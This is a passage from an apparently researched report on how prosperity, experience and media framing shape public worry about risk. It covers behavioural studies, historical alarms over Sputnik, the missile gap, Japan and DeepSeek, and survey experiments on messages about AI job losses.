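The complaint was common before Sputnik. According to the history magazine American Heritage, the Republicans had just made a film called *These Peaceful and Prosperous Years*, and critics already saw the same abundance as a sign of complacency. By October the boom was ending. The Globalist's *The Sputnik Shock* (2007) notes that the Dow Jones share index had fallen 21% since July 12. Americans became alarmed as their prosperity weakened, which fits Lippmann's theory, but the satellite is a much more obvious cause of their alarm.

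Some Americans had also expected the Russians to launch first. The day before it printed the column, the Los Angeles Times noted in an editorial that a trade magazine had made clear in July that they probably would. To show that comfort delayed everyone else, Lippmann would have needed an example of a poorer or more anxious country that noticed such dangers sooner. Rich countries that were surprised by a rival are also easier to remember than those that prepared in time.

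After 20 years of writing a syndicated column, Lippmann told readers "how much safer it is to prophesy disaster" than to express hope, according to Time. If the disaster doesn't happen, the columnist can suggest that his warning prevented it, and people who warn about AI can do the same.

### Useful things seem safer

Prosperity could dull concern through the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risks and benefits by an overall feeling. Someone who likes a technology for its benefits will also tend to think it safe. When people rate technologies, they tend to rate the more beneficial ones as less risky. In reality, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all, because people rarely tolerate an activity that is both dangerous and useless.

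*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 54 Australian psychology students rated 23 activities and technologies, such as bicycles and chemical plants. About half had only five seconds for each answer, which left little time to weigh pros and cons. For each item, the researchers checked whether students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none.

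In the second experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each and rated them again. One text described the good safety record of nuclear power without mentioning its benefits, yet the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Individual reactions varied a lot. When a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

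Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 Americans and Britons. These are the average changes in the rating that the text did not mention:

| Subject of the text | Other rating | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk | Up | −0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
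| Low risks | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |

Contrary to the prediction, people who read that a technology had few benefits did not come to think it riskier. The other three results are convincing, but they don't prove that feelings are the cause, because people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. Efendic and colleagues also found that ratings of risk and benefit were slightly more closely linked among people in a pleasant mood. This result comes closest to Lippmann's idea, but few participants were in a bad mood, and being cheerful is different from being rich.

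The affect heuristic fits AI better than it fits Sputnik, because AI is a useful product as well as a possible danger, while Soviet rockets gave Americans no benefit that could have made the rockets seem safer. In the British experiment with ChatGPT, people who had just used it were less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity. But the heuristic depends on the benefit of the thing being judged, so a pleasant life in general needn't make AI seem safe, and a chatbot's help with an email is no reason to feel safer about China. The heuristic may also affect poll answers more than laws, because a respondent answers in seconds and a legislator can spend months on a bill.

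### Disasters that have not happened yet

People also give a rare danger more or less weight depending on how they learn about it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had 100 students in Israel choose between gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabeled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one for real money.

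In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 points, which is slightly worse on average, at −3.2. The gamble was chosen by 36% of the students who read the odds, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing the buttons.

Part of the reason is that the students typically tried each button only about seven times. If a disaster has a 10% chance on each press, the chance of seven presses without one is 0.9^7, or 48%. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, but only 6 of the 13 who saw it at least that often did. Recent results also influenced the students more than earlier ones did. Across the six problems, the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of choices and the first half 59%.

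According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that the whole effect might be sampling error. The students may have weighed what they saw sensibly but seen too little. The results for this gamble are consistent with that, since six out of 13 is 46%, not far from the 36% among students who read the odds, but the numbers are too small to settle the question. If Fox and Hadar are right, telling people the odds should help, but perhaps not for long. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they avoid the gamble at first but come to prefer it after fewer than five rounds of feedback.

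This could apply to danger between states. Suppose the chance of a war between great powers is 2% a year. There is about a 55% chance of 30 years without one, after which nobody under 30 would remember such a war. The same could happen with AI at work. If Dana's employer lets an AI agent pay invoices, and each week there is a 1% chance that it makes a ruinous mistake, there is an 82% chance of 20 weeks without one, by which time the employer may have stopped checking.

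Real dangers differ from these gambles because nobody can look up the odds of a war or an AI catastrophe, and because the largest loss in the experiment was worth only 64 cents. Experience also made the students neglect rare good outcomes. When one option had a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 48% of those who read the odds chose it, compared with 20% of those who sampled. Someone who relies on experience may therefore ignore AI's greatest benefits as well as its worst dangers. This effect does not depend on wealth, so a poor country that had been at peace for 30 years would be just as likely to forget what war is like.

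### Growing up in good times

Living through good or bad economic times changes how people treat risk, at least with their money. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Malmendier and Nagel examined the popular belief that people who lived through the Great Depression avoided risky investments for the rest of their lives. They used surveys of American households from the 1960s to 2007 and calculated the stock returns each head of household had lived through since birth. They estimated from the data how much weight to give each year, and recent years counted most.

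Households that had lived through higher returns were more willing to take financial risks and more likely to own stocks. Among households that owned stocks, those that had lived through higher returns also put a larger share of their money into them. Malmendier and Nagel compared older and younger people in the same year, so a change in the national mood can't explain the result. They also controlled for age, income and wealth.

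They use the 2008 crash to show the size of the effect. Stocks returned about −36% that year after inflation, 44 percentage points less than their long-run average of 8.2%. The year had a weight of 6.7% in the average return a 30-year-old had experienced, so it lowered that average by about 3 points (44 × 0.067). By their estimate, this would reduce the share of 30-year-olds who own stocks by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 20%. The effect on 60-year-olds would be half as large. By the time the 30-year-old turns 60, the weight of 2008 will have fallen to 1.7%.

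The published version of *Depression Babies* also reports that people who had experienced low returns over their lives were more pessimistic about future returns. A generation raised in good times might therefore expect less trouble and take more risks, much as Lippmann feared.

But the effect is narrow. Malmendier and Nagel found that stock returns influenced whether people bought stocks but not whether they bought bonds, and that bond returns influenced only bond purchases. If returns on one kind of asset don't affect whether people buy the other, a good decade for stocks seems unlikely to change how they see the Chinese army or an AI that its makers can't control.

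### Building behind the levee

Protection can also increase the damage a disaster does. A levee keeps a river out in most years, so people build behind it, and the rare flood that overtops it destroys far more than it would have before. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, calls this the safe development paradox and says it helps explain Katrina's enormous losses in New Orleans in 2005. He argues that the federal government substantially increased the potential for catastrophic damage by trying to make hazardous areas safer.

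The average yearly loss from floods is the chance of a flood in a given year multiplied by the number of houses it would destroy. Suppose a levee cuts that chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and the number of houses that a flood would destroy then grows from 100 to 2,000. The average loss doubles, from 10 houses a year to 20. If the number grows only to 500, the average loss falls to 5 houses a year, but a flood that gets past the levee destroys five times as many houses as before.

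This can happen even if every owner behind the levee knows the odds and is right that it makes her house safer. It is also hard to tell how much development a levee causes, because people settle beside rivers for other reasons, such as trade and good soil.

Burby's second paradox is that local officials pay too little attention to limiting disaster damage, although their own citizens suffer most from it. One likely reason is that new houses bring in taxes every year, while a flood may come long after a mayor has left office. Burby argues that local governments can reduce the losses with comprehensive plans.

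An alliance or a technological lead can make a state less prepared for danger, much as a levee can for people living beside a river. A country that trusts its ally may spend less on its own army. American limits on chip exports could have a similar effect if officials rely on them and neglect to prepare for China catching up. The comparison is imperfect because a rival, unlike a river, responds to such barriers, for example by building its own chip industry. The comparison fits AI safety more closely. Better safeguards may persuade companies to give AI more important work, so that failures become rarer but do more harm.

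### Rich and poor countries

People in richer countries worry more about AI on the whole, the opposite of what we would expect if prosperity dulled concern. In Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. Ipsos's *The British reserve* reports that AI products and services made 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50% across all the countries, and 29% excited, compared with 51%. People were also anxious in the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, which are also rich and English-speaking.

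This counts against the simple version of the argument but doesn't refute every version. Ipsos asked about products and services, and a Briton who dislikes AI customer service may never think about the contest between the United States and China. People who answer online surveys in poorer countries also tend to be better off than their neighbors, so the excited Indonesians may be prosperous by local standards.

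Prosperity can also mean rising incomes rather than high ones. Indonesians and Malaysians are poorer than Britons on average, but many have seen living standards improve quickly during their lives. If Malmendier and Nagel's effect extended beyond investments, such people would be more willing to take a chance on a new technology. Growth, unlike wealth, could then explain why people in poorer countries are less nervous.

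Expected benefits may matter too. In an earlier survey, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), excitement tended to be highest in countries where most people thought AI would help the economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. The affect heuristic would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary reasoning, since people have good reason to be excited about something they expect to make them richer. People can also be excited and nervous at the same time. On average, 52% were excited and 53% were nervous, so at least 5% were both.

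Stanford HAI offers another possible explanation. Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic about AI, and they also have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it. People who believe that a competent government has AI under control may feel safe, whatever their income.

### Richer and poorer Americans

Comparing richer and poorer people within one country would remove the differences between governments and economies. Education is a rough proxy for income, because graduates earn more on average. More educated Americans were more worried about job losses in Anthropic's survey and keener on American leadership in Pew's, so richer people don't seem to care less.

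However, graduates do more of the office work that AI is good at, so they may worry about their jobs despite their incomes rather than because of them. A better test would compare people with similar education and jobs but different savings.

The fall in AI-related share prices in autumn 2026 allows another test. If prosperity dulls concern, worry about AI should have risen more among people who lost money than among people who owned no shares. AP-NORC and Politico ran their polls on AI's speed and dangers in September, before the worst of the fall, so their results can serve as a baseline. A pollster could ask the same questions again and compare shareholders with everyone else.

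There are reasons to expect little change. In Efendic and colleagues' experiment, people who learned that a technology had few benefits did not think it more dangerous. Even the crash of 2008 lowered a 30-year-old's experienced return by only about three points, and the falls of autumn 2026 were much smaller. People may also take a drop in AI shares as a sign that the technology has disappointed, and could then worry less about AI even though they are poorer.

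### Worried, but about other things first

Lippmann's complaint about purpose fits the results of these tests better than the claim that comfortable people don't notice danger. Prosperity may leave people as worried as before but less inclined to act on it. Similarly, many American voters tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast but rank it low as an issue.

The difference between description and experience may help explain why someone can be sincerely alarmed about AI in a poll and ignore it at an election. A pollster who asks whether AI could destroy humanity is describing a rare disaster, and people give described disasters a lot of weight. When they vote, they may rely more on experience, and in most people's experience AI has done little harm. This is only a conjecture, because Hertwig and colleagues studied small gambles.

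The profits from AI could also weaken the will to restrain it. A landowner behind a levee has a reason to oppose a ban on building even if she understands the flood risk. Similarly, a retired teacher whose pension fund owns AI shares may lose money if the government delays a new model. AI companies' employees and the governments that tax those companies also have a financial interest in avoiding delays. Explaining the dangers better would not remove these interests.

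The AI industry's campaign against Alex Bores is some evidence that profits influence politics. But profit doesn't always make companies resist rules. OpenAI supports a legal duty to publish progress, although publishing figures costs a company much less than delaying a model would. Researchers could test the idea on ordinary people by reminding a random half of a group of pension savers that their fund owns AI shares, then asking all of them whether the government should be able to delay a dangerous model.

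### Insecurity as a distraction

Poverty and insecurity may also crowd out worry about distant risks. On this view, people can worry about only so much at once, so someone who could lose her home this winter has little attention left for what AI might do in 2035. This would explain why nervousness about AI is higher in rich countries. It also offers a reason other than complacency for AI's low place among voters' priorities, since voters who are struggling with rent may rank it last.

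The events of 1957 fit this view less well, because Americans became alarmed about Sputnik while share prices were falling. But Sputnik hardly felt distant. On the evening of the launch, NBC interrupted its programs to play the satellite's radio signal, according to American Heritage.

A recession would help show which view is right. If comfort distracts people from AI, the issue should rise among voters' priorities as their incomes fall, and if insecurity distracts them, it should drop. Pollsters would have to ask about jobs separately from the contest with China, because AI is not a distant risk to people who expect it to replace them. Fear of losing work to AI could increase in a recession while interest in the contest declined.

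Both views could be right about different people, since the poor may be too busy to think about AI and the rich too comfortable. But a theory that allows for low concern in both groups can fit almost any poll, unless its supporters predict which income group will be most concerned.

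## Sputnik, the missile gap, Japan and DeepSeek

Since 1957, politicians and journalists have repeatedly warned Americans that a rival was overtaking them in technology. Four examples are the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, Japan's economic rise in the 1980s, and the release of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Old polls and declassified records make it possible to compare what citizens believed with what officials knew and what turned out to be true. Americans sometimes underestimated the rival, but in at least two of the four cases the alarm was exaggerated.

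### Sputnik

The usual account is that Americans panicked when Sputnik went into orbit on October 4, 1957. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* describes a "Pearl Harbor" effect on public opinion. NASA also summarizes an informal analysis made less than two weeks after the launch by the United States Information Agency, which promoted the country's image abroad. The agency concluded that Americans widely accepted Soviet claims of superiority, and that "near-hysteria" in the United States was making friendly countries more worried too.

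The polls showed a much milder reaction. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them a year later at a Washington seminar, recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). In an Opinion Research Corporation survey, 46% thought the United States was at least level with Russia, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 13% thought it had fallen dangerously behind. Only half of the people Gallup polled in Washington and Chicago saw Sputnik as a blow to American prestige. Six in ten expected the United States to make the next great advance.

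In Minnesota, 65% of people thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet one. It took almost four months, until January 31, 1958. They underestimated how far behind their country was, and many AI researchers now think voters are making the same kind of mistake.

Few people knew enough to judge Sputnik. Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. In Baltimore, 60% had heard of one but only about 17% had a realistic idea of what it was, and these shares hardly changed after Sputnik despite the many articles published. More than half of the Baltimore respondents had no idea how the Russians had launched it. Two months after the launch, only about 4% of Americans had seen either of the first two Sputniks. Some of those who had were thrilled, including a writer in PBS's *Sputnik's Impact on America* who remembers watching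 from a college football field, "electrified, delirious".

Michael concluded that if Sputnik traumatized anyone, it was people in Washington. He thought that leaders had judged the public's interest by the amount of news coverage, and that they read unrepresentative newspapers. The New York Times ran an unusual three-row headline, while the Milwaukee Sentinel put a short article on page three, and most Americans' reaction was closer to the Sentinel's. Many politicians, officers and journalists also used the satellite to pursue old grievances. Another speaker at the seminar, Raymond Bauer, described a similar error about tariffs. Polls showed majority support for the law that let the government lower tariffs, but 90% of the mail to Congress favored protection.

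The polls are stronger evidence against general panic than against worry. Several covered only one city or state, and the record of Michael's talk gives few dates or sample sizes. About half of the Opinion Research Corporation's respondents thought their country was behind. The journalist Samuel Lubell interviewed people in New Jersey and sensed misgivings beneath their apparent unconcern. Opinion may also have changed after the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed in December, when the rocket exploded on the launch pad.

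Officials had less reason to be surprised. According to American Heritage, the Soviet government had announced several times that it would launch a satellite. President Eisenhower's administration even saw an advantage in Sputnik, because it crossed other countries' borders without diplomatic protest and so set a precedent for American spy satellites. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* quotes Donald Quarles, a senior defense official, who told Eisenhower four days after the launch that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". Eisenhower could hardly use this argument to reassure voters, since it would have revealed his plans for spy satellites.

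Major policy changes followed in 1958. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later paid for the forerunner of the internet. Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. If Michael was right, none of this required a frightened public. Leaders may have acted because they were alarmed and thought voters were too.

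### The missile gap

The rocket that launched Sputnik was a modified intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. According to a CIA history (1975), American intelligence agencies judged in December 1957 that the Soviet ICBM program had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash program. Many politicians came to believe the Soviet Union would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States.

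This supposed lead was a forecast that compared the number of missiles the United States planned to build with the number analysts expected the Soviets to have, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* The space historian Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that Air Force analysts thought there could be hundreds of Soviet ICBMs, while CIA analysts thought there were no more than a dozen; the true number was four.

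John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. Spiked's *Sputnik* (2007) says he joined critics who blamed Eisenhower's tight military budgets for a shortage of bombers and missiles. Day rejects the common story that Kennedy wasn't told of doubts about the gap until he took office. Military Wiki, an online encyclopedia, says the CIA's director briefed him on the conflicting estimates in July 1960, four months before the election.

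*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird, 2013) credits the correction to new sources of evidence, the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites, which photographed Soviet territory. In January 1961, Kennedy's new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy went through the Corona pictures themselves. They found no Soviet launchers, which were large enough to spot easily. In February, McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs.

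That September, the intelligence agencies made what they called a "sharp downward revision". The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, still well above Day's count. According to the estimate, the first Soviet ICBM worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders had probably decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller one. Tests of new rockets were going badly, with only about half of 26 launches that year generally successful. Analysts who had expected hundreds of missiles knew the Soviets could build an ICBM, but wrongly assumed they would quickly build many.

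The Air Force still disagreed. Its intelligence chief put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and expected about 250 by mid-1963, when the other agencies expected 75 to 125. He argued partly that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy pointed to a large force. But Soviet leaders had an interest in looking stronger than they were, and according to the same report, they had worked hard through propaganda to create an image of great ICBM strength. The Air Force also had an interest in a high estimate, since it would operate most of the American missiles built in response.

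It is less clear how many voters believed in the gap. Kennedy's speeches show that he expected the issue to win votes, but that is weak evidence of what people thought before they heard him. Those who believed him could not check his claims because the photographs were secret. A draft paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the intelligence estimates of 1957 to 1960 contributed to the crisis but did not cause it.

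The missile buildup continued despite better information. In March 1961, the month after McNamara's statement, Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up production of the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. Belief in Soviet superiority had helped create support for more missiles, and that support remained after the belief faded. There were also other arguments for these missiles, such as their ability to survive a surprise attack.

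### Japan

Japan's rise alarmed Americans more gradually, and the alarm had a real basis. In the 1980s Japanese companies took over much of the market for cars and consumer electronics, and overtook American companies in memory chips. They also bought famous American properties. The blog post *Magazine covers on Japan's rise (1988-1990)* (2008) lists cover stories such as "Where Will Japan Strike Next" in Fortune and "Japan Invades Hollywood" in Newsweek. It also quotes Helen Bentley, a member of Congress, who said in 1990 that the United States was "rapidly becoming a colony of Japan". Responsible Statecraft mentions a book called *The Coming War with Japan*.

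The best evidence of public opinion comes from early 1989, when Gallup interviewed about 2,000 adults in person for around an hour each. Times Mirror's *The People, the Press & Politics* (1989) reported that a "huge proportion" saw Japan as the world's leading economic power. Gallup also questioned 150 American leaders in business, finance and government, and 72% said the United States still led. Japanese investors were even more confident in America, and only 8% expected Japan to replace it as the leading economic power over the next decade.

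The leaders and the investors were right. Japan's economy was smaller than America's even in 1989. In the early 1990s, Japanese share and land prices collapsed and growth almost stopped. The buyers of Rockefeller Center, whose purchase had become a symbol of Japanese power, later sold it at a loss.

Americans knew the broad facts but exaggerated the scale. In the same Gallup survey, 83% knew that the United States had a trade deficit with Japan, but only 4% knew that foreigners of all nationalities owned less than 5% of the country's privately held land (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989).

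Whether Americans came to fear Japan more than the Soviet Union, as writers often claim, depends on the poll question. Unpopular Front's *The Almost Rising Sun* cites a 1989 survey in which seven in ten respondents considered Japan's economy a more serious threat than the Soviet Union. *Anatomy of a Scare* (2009) mentions a poll with a similar result, taken shortly after President Reagan left office in January 1989. But in an unpublished Gallup poll from December 1988, only 8% named Japan as the main international threat, while a majority named Iran or Libya. A question that offers only Japan and the Soviet Union can make Japan look like the greatest fear when people are more worried about another country.

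Fear of the Soviet Union was also falling, so Japan could pass it in such a comparison without anyone fearing Japan more. In early 1989, 79% of Americans thought tensions with the Soviets had eased. 9% named international tensions as the country's most important problem, down from 63% in 1963, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Military Threats Plummets but Nation Worries About Japan*. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1990 Chicago Council Survey* described the "virtual disappearance" of concern about a worldwide communist threat.

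Many people with an opinion on Japan were not following the news about it. When Japanese investors bought Rockefeller Center in late 1989, only 10% of Americans followed the story very closely, according to a survey archived by the Pew Research Center (1989). In the same survey, 47% named the opening of the Berlin Wall and the changes in Eastern Europe as the year's most important news.

The 1989 survey also bears on Walter Lippmann's idea that prosperity dulls people. Times Mirror thought six years of good times had had "an anesthetizing effect", because people worried about American competitiveness without becoming gloomy or demanding much more protection from imports. The pollsters thought a weaker economy could change this. A recession began the next year, and by early 1992 seven in ten Americans saw Japan as a threat, but they were less hostile than the pollsters had feared. Half thought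 Japan was being unfairly blamed for a trade crisis that America had caused, and the Los Angeles Times' *Public's Views of Japan Mixed, Contradictory* (1992) reported that frustration had not grown into a backlash.

The main policies came before these polls. In 1987, the Reagan administration put 100% tariffs on some Japanese electronics in a dispute over computer chips. The same year, 14 American companies formed Sematech, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing, and the Defense Department soon paid about half its costs. Chipmakers had lobbied for help, and Pentagon advisers had warned that the armed forces were becoming dependent on foreign chips. American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in the early 1990s, though economists disagree about how much Sematech contributed.

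### DeepSeek

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), an analysis by an economist at Italy's central bank, finds that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. Developers building on R1 paid about a twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported that training the model underneath R1 cost only $5.6 million, but this figure left out earlier research and experiments, and later analyses questioned the company's cost claims.

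DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded on both the Apple and Google stores, according to RAND. Investors took a few days to react, but on January 27, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its value. Investors reasoned that AI companies would buy fewer chips if a leading model needed so little computing power. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and President Trump called it a "wake-up call", according to CSET's *The DeepSeek Frenzy*.

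Specialists had less reason to be shocked. The month before, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had written about DeepSeek's efficient V3 model, the one to which the $5.6 million figure applied. The public record does not show what American intelligence agencies knew about the company. But the government had restricted chip exports to China since 2022, so officials clearly took Chinese AI seriously before R1 appeared.

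Two polls on either side of the share-price fall show almost no change among the public. Ipsos (2025) surveyed Americans on January 14 and 15, and again on January 28 and 29. The percentage who said they were familiar with AI went from 73% to 71%, and the percentage who thought the world was changing too fast went from 78% to 77%. Chance could explain both differences. The questions weren't about China, though, so the polls would have missed a change in views of who was ahead.

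DeepSeek caused a 17% fall in the value of one of the world's largest companies. Three weeks later, in mid-February, Morning Consult asked 2,076 registered voters about DeepSeek by name for ARI, an organization that campaigns for AI regulation. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 57% had never heard of it, and another 26% had heard of it but didn't know much.

Other polls found concern about China, but they can't show that DeepSeek caused it. At the end of January, Issues & Insights' *A 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) reported that 60% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that China might surpass the United States in AI, and 54% wanted the government to invest more. The pollster gave no earlier figures for comparison. In ARI's poll, 47% of voters said that Chinese advances threatened national security, and another 30% said that China could overtake the American economy. But the pollster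 first told them that China's latest models were "on par" with American ones, so people who had never heard of DeepSeek could learn of the supposed threat from the question and then report that it worried them. In the same survey, more voters were optimistic about America's ability to compete in technology (47%) than concerned about it (34%), which resembles the calm response to Sputnik.

DeepSeek did not become much better known over the following year. In March 2026, *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that 42% of registered voters had heard of the company, compared with 43% of respondents in the ARI poll. The two surveys used different panels and questions, so a small rise or fall is possible. Alvarez and colleagues also listed an invented company, and only 1.8% claimed to know it, which suggests that few people were bluffing.

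Attention to DeepSeek faded quickly even among people who follow AI. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked posts by academics, artists and people interested in AI on the social network Bluesky. The release of R1 produced the highest peak in posts about any of the five model families they followed between January 2025 and August 2026. Posts about DeepSeek then fell to a low level and did not recover.

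By June 2026, Americans who told Pew that China was ahead in AI outnumbered those who said the United States was by three to one. DeepSeek may have helped form that belief, perhaps among people who remember a news story about a Chinese breakthrough but not the company's name. Nobody can say how much the belief grew without answers to the same question from before January 2025.

DeepSeek's influence on the policies that followed is also easy to overstate, because two of them began before the market reacted to R1 and Nvidia's shares fell. Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers, on January 21, the day after R1's release. Issues & Insights suggests that worry about China might help explain the announcement. On January 23, Trump ordered the AI Action Plan that his administration published in July under the title "Winning the Race". DW links that plan to the DeepSeek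 shock. DeepSeek may still have affected the plan's content and made it easier to defend.

The alarm also did not lead to steadily tougher policy. In ARI's poll, 73% of voters agreed with restricting chip sales to China, in response to a question that explained how China relied on American designs. Within a year, Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell a limited number of its H200 chips to China, with a 25% tariff. Experts told PolitiFact that this would reduce America's lead.

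The alarm was partly right. R1 was close to the best American models, and models from outside the leading American companies have since gained many users. On OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to different models, closed models from the top four American companies fell from 64% of traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. But total traffic grew so fast that those companies' own traffic still rose almost fortyfold. Investors were wrong to expect weaker demand for chips. Cheaper AI led people to use much more of it, so Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

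A second release shows how much the market's reaction to R1 depended on investors' interpretation of it. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was also close to the best American models but not especially cheap. The Nasdaq 100 fell 3.1%, almost the same as after R1. But Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while the Chinese AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35% and 17%. Taboga thinks investors saw R1 as news about how many chips AI needs and Kimi K3 as news about competition between model makers. He warns that other events, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, also moved prices that week.

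### Leaders, the public and alarm

| Episode | The public | Leaders and specialists | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | Mostly calm, and too confident of catching up quickly | Alarmed in Washington, though Eisenhower saw an advantage | The United States needed almost four months to launch a satellite |
| Missile gap | Few means of checking the claims | Divided, with the Air Force most alarmed | The Soviets had four ICBMs |
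| Japan | Saw Japan as the top economy | Mostly saw the United States as the top economy | Japan's growth almost stopped |
| DeepSeek | Mostly unaware of it | Investors sold chip shares | R1 was a strong model, but chip demand kept growing |

The launch of Sputnik and the release of DeepSeek's R1 each had a much clearer effect on politicians, journalists or investors than on the public, partly because reacting to such news is part of these groups' jobs. A fund manager who ignored R1 could have lost a great deal of money by Monday evening, a risk most people did not face.

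With Japan the pattern was reversed, and the American public worried more than its leaders did. Americans could see Japanese competition firsthand in the cars in their neighbors' driveways. But the popularity of those cars was poor evidence of the size of Japan's economy. People who judge a rival by the products they see can overrate it as easily as underrate it.

People with more information still sometimes exaggerated. Air Force analysts had access to secret intelligence, but their estimates were further from the truth than the CIA's. Investors in January 2025 knew far more about AI than most voters, yet they misread what R1 meant for chips. Warnings about China's AI from well-informed people therefore deserve attention, but citizens who discount them don't necessarily misunderstand the issue.

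Many of those who raised the alarm stood to gain from it, including a presidential candidate, the Air Force and American chipmakers. That is a reason to look for evidence from someone with less to gain, as McNamara did when he examined the photographs himself. Such warnings can still be true, and the chipmakers really were losing ground to Japan.

These four episodes can't show how often the public misjudges a rival. They are famous because they caused alarm, so they leave out cases in which a rival pulled ahead and few Americans noticed. China's rise to dominance in batteries may be one. Sputnik and the missile gap also involved the same rival in the same years, so they are closer to one case than two. All four are cases of American reactions, and only DeepSeek has matching polls from just before and just after the event.

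A fairer test would start with a list of technologies in which a foreign country caught up with or overtook the United States, chosen without regard to how people reacted. Researchers could then look for polls and news coverage from each period. If most of these advances drew little notice, the claim that Americans underestimate their rivals would be stronger than these four episodes suggest.

### How the contest over AI differs

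Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments built Sputnik, the missiles, and the satellites that the United States used to count Soviet missiles. This makes the contest easier to judge in one way, because anyone with enough hardware could download DeepSeek's R1 and test it, while no voter in 1960 could count Soviet launchers. But a company can keep its best model private, and a photograph of a data center doesn't show what the models inside can do. Officials may have to rely on companies for evidence that they once collected themselves.

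Unlike Sputnik or a Soviet missile, AI is also a product that people use every day. DeepSeek's app topped the download charts because people wanted to try a free and useful product, even though it was a supposed threat. RAND contrasts Americans' concern about Chinese leadership in AI with their demand for Chinese apps, including TikTok, which a third of adults use. The closest parallel is the Japanese car, which people could resent as a sign of national decline and still buy because it was reliable.

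The older contests were easier to score. A satellite was either in orbit or not, and a count of launchers in the Corona photographs could settle the argument over the missile gap. When Gallup asked about the space race in 1965, both countries were trying to reach the Moon. In an article reposted on SemiWiki, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim points out that people have many different ideas of what companies and governments are racing toward, and spreading AI through the economy is only one of them. People would have to agree on what to count before they could settle who is ahead in AI. A country could have the strongest model and still be slower to put AI to use in its factories and hospitals.

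## Experiments with messages about AI

Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether forecasts, headlines and political statements about AI change people's views. These messages often changed what people believed about AI but had much less effect on which policies they supported.

### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI taking jobs when told it will happen soon. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three forecasts that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to the abstract of their paper, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), people given earlier dates were generally no more concerned about job losses than people given later ones. They were also no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits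 on automation or money for retraining.

Menon and Zhang then combined the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group. People who had read any forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, and the date in the forecast made little difference. Their views on policy were the same as the control group's.

The experiment could have missed small effects. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people, and two groups of that size can differ by five or six percentage points on a yes-or-no question by chance alone. This may be why another UC Merced article, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports instead that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious.

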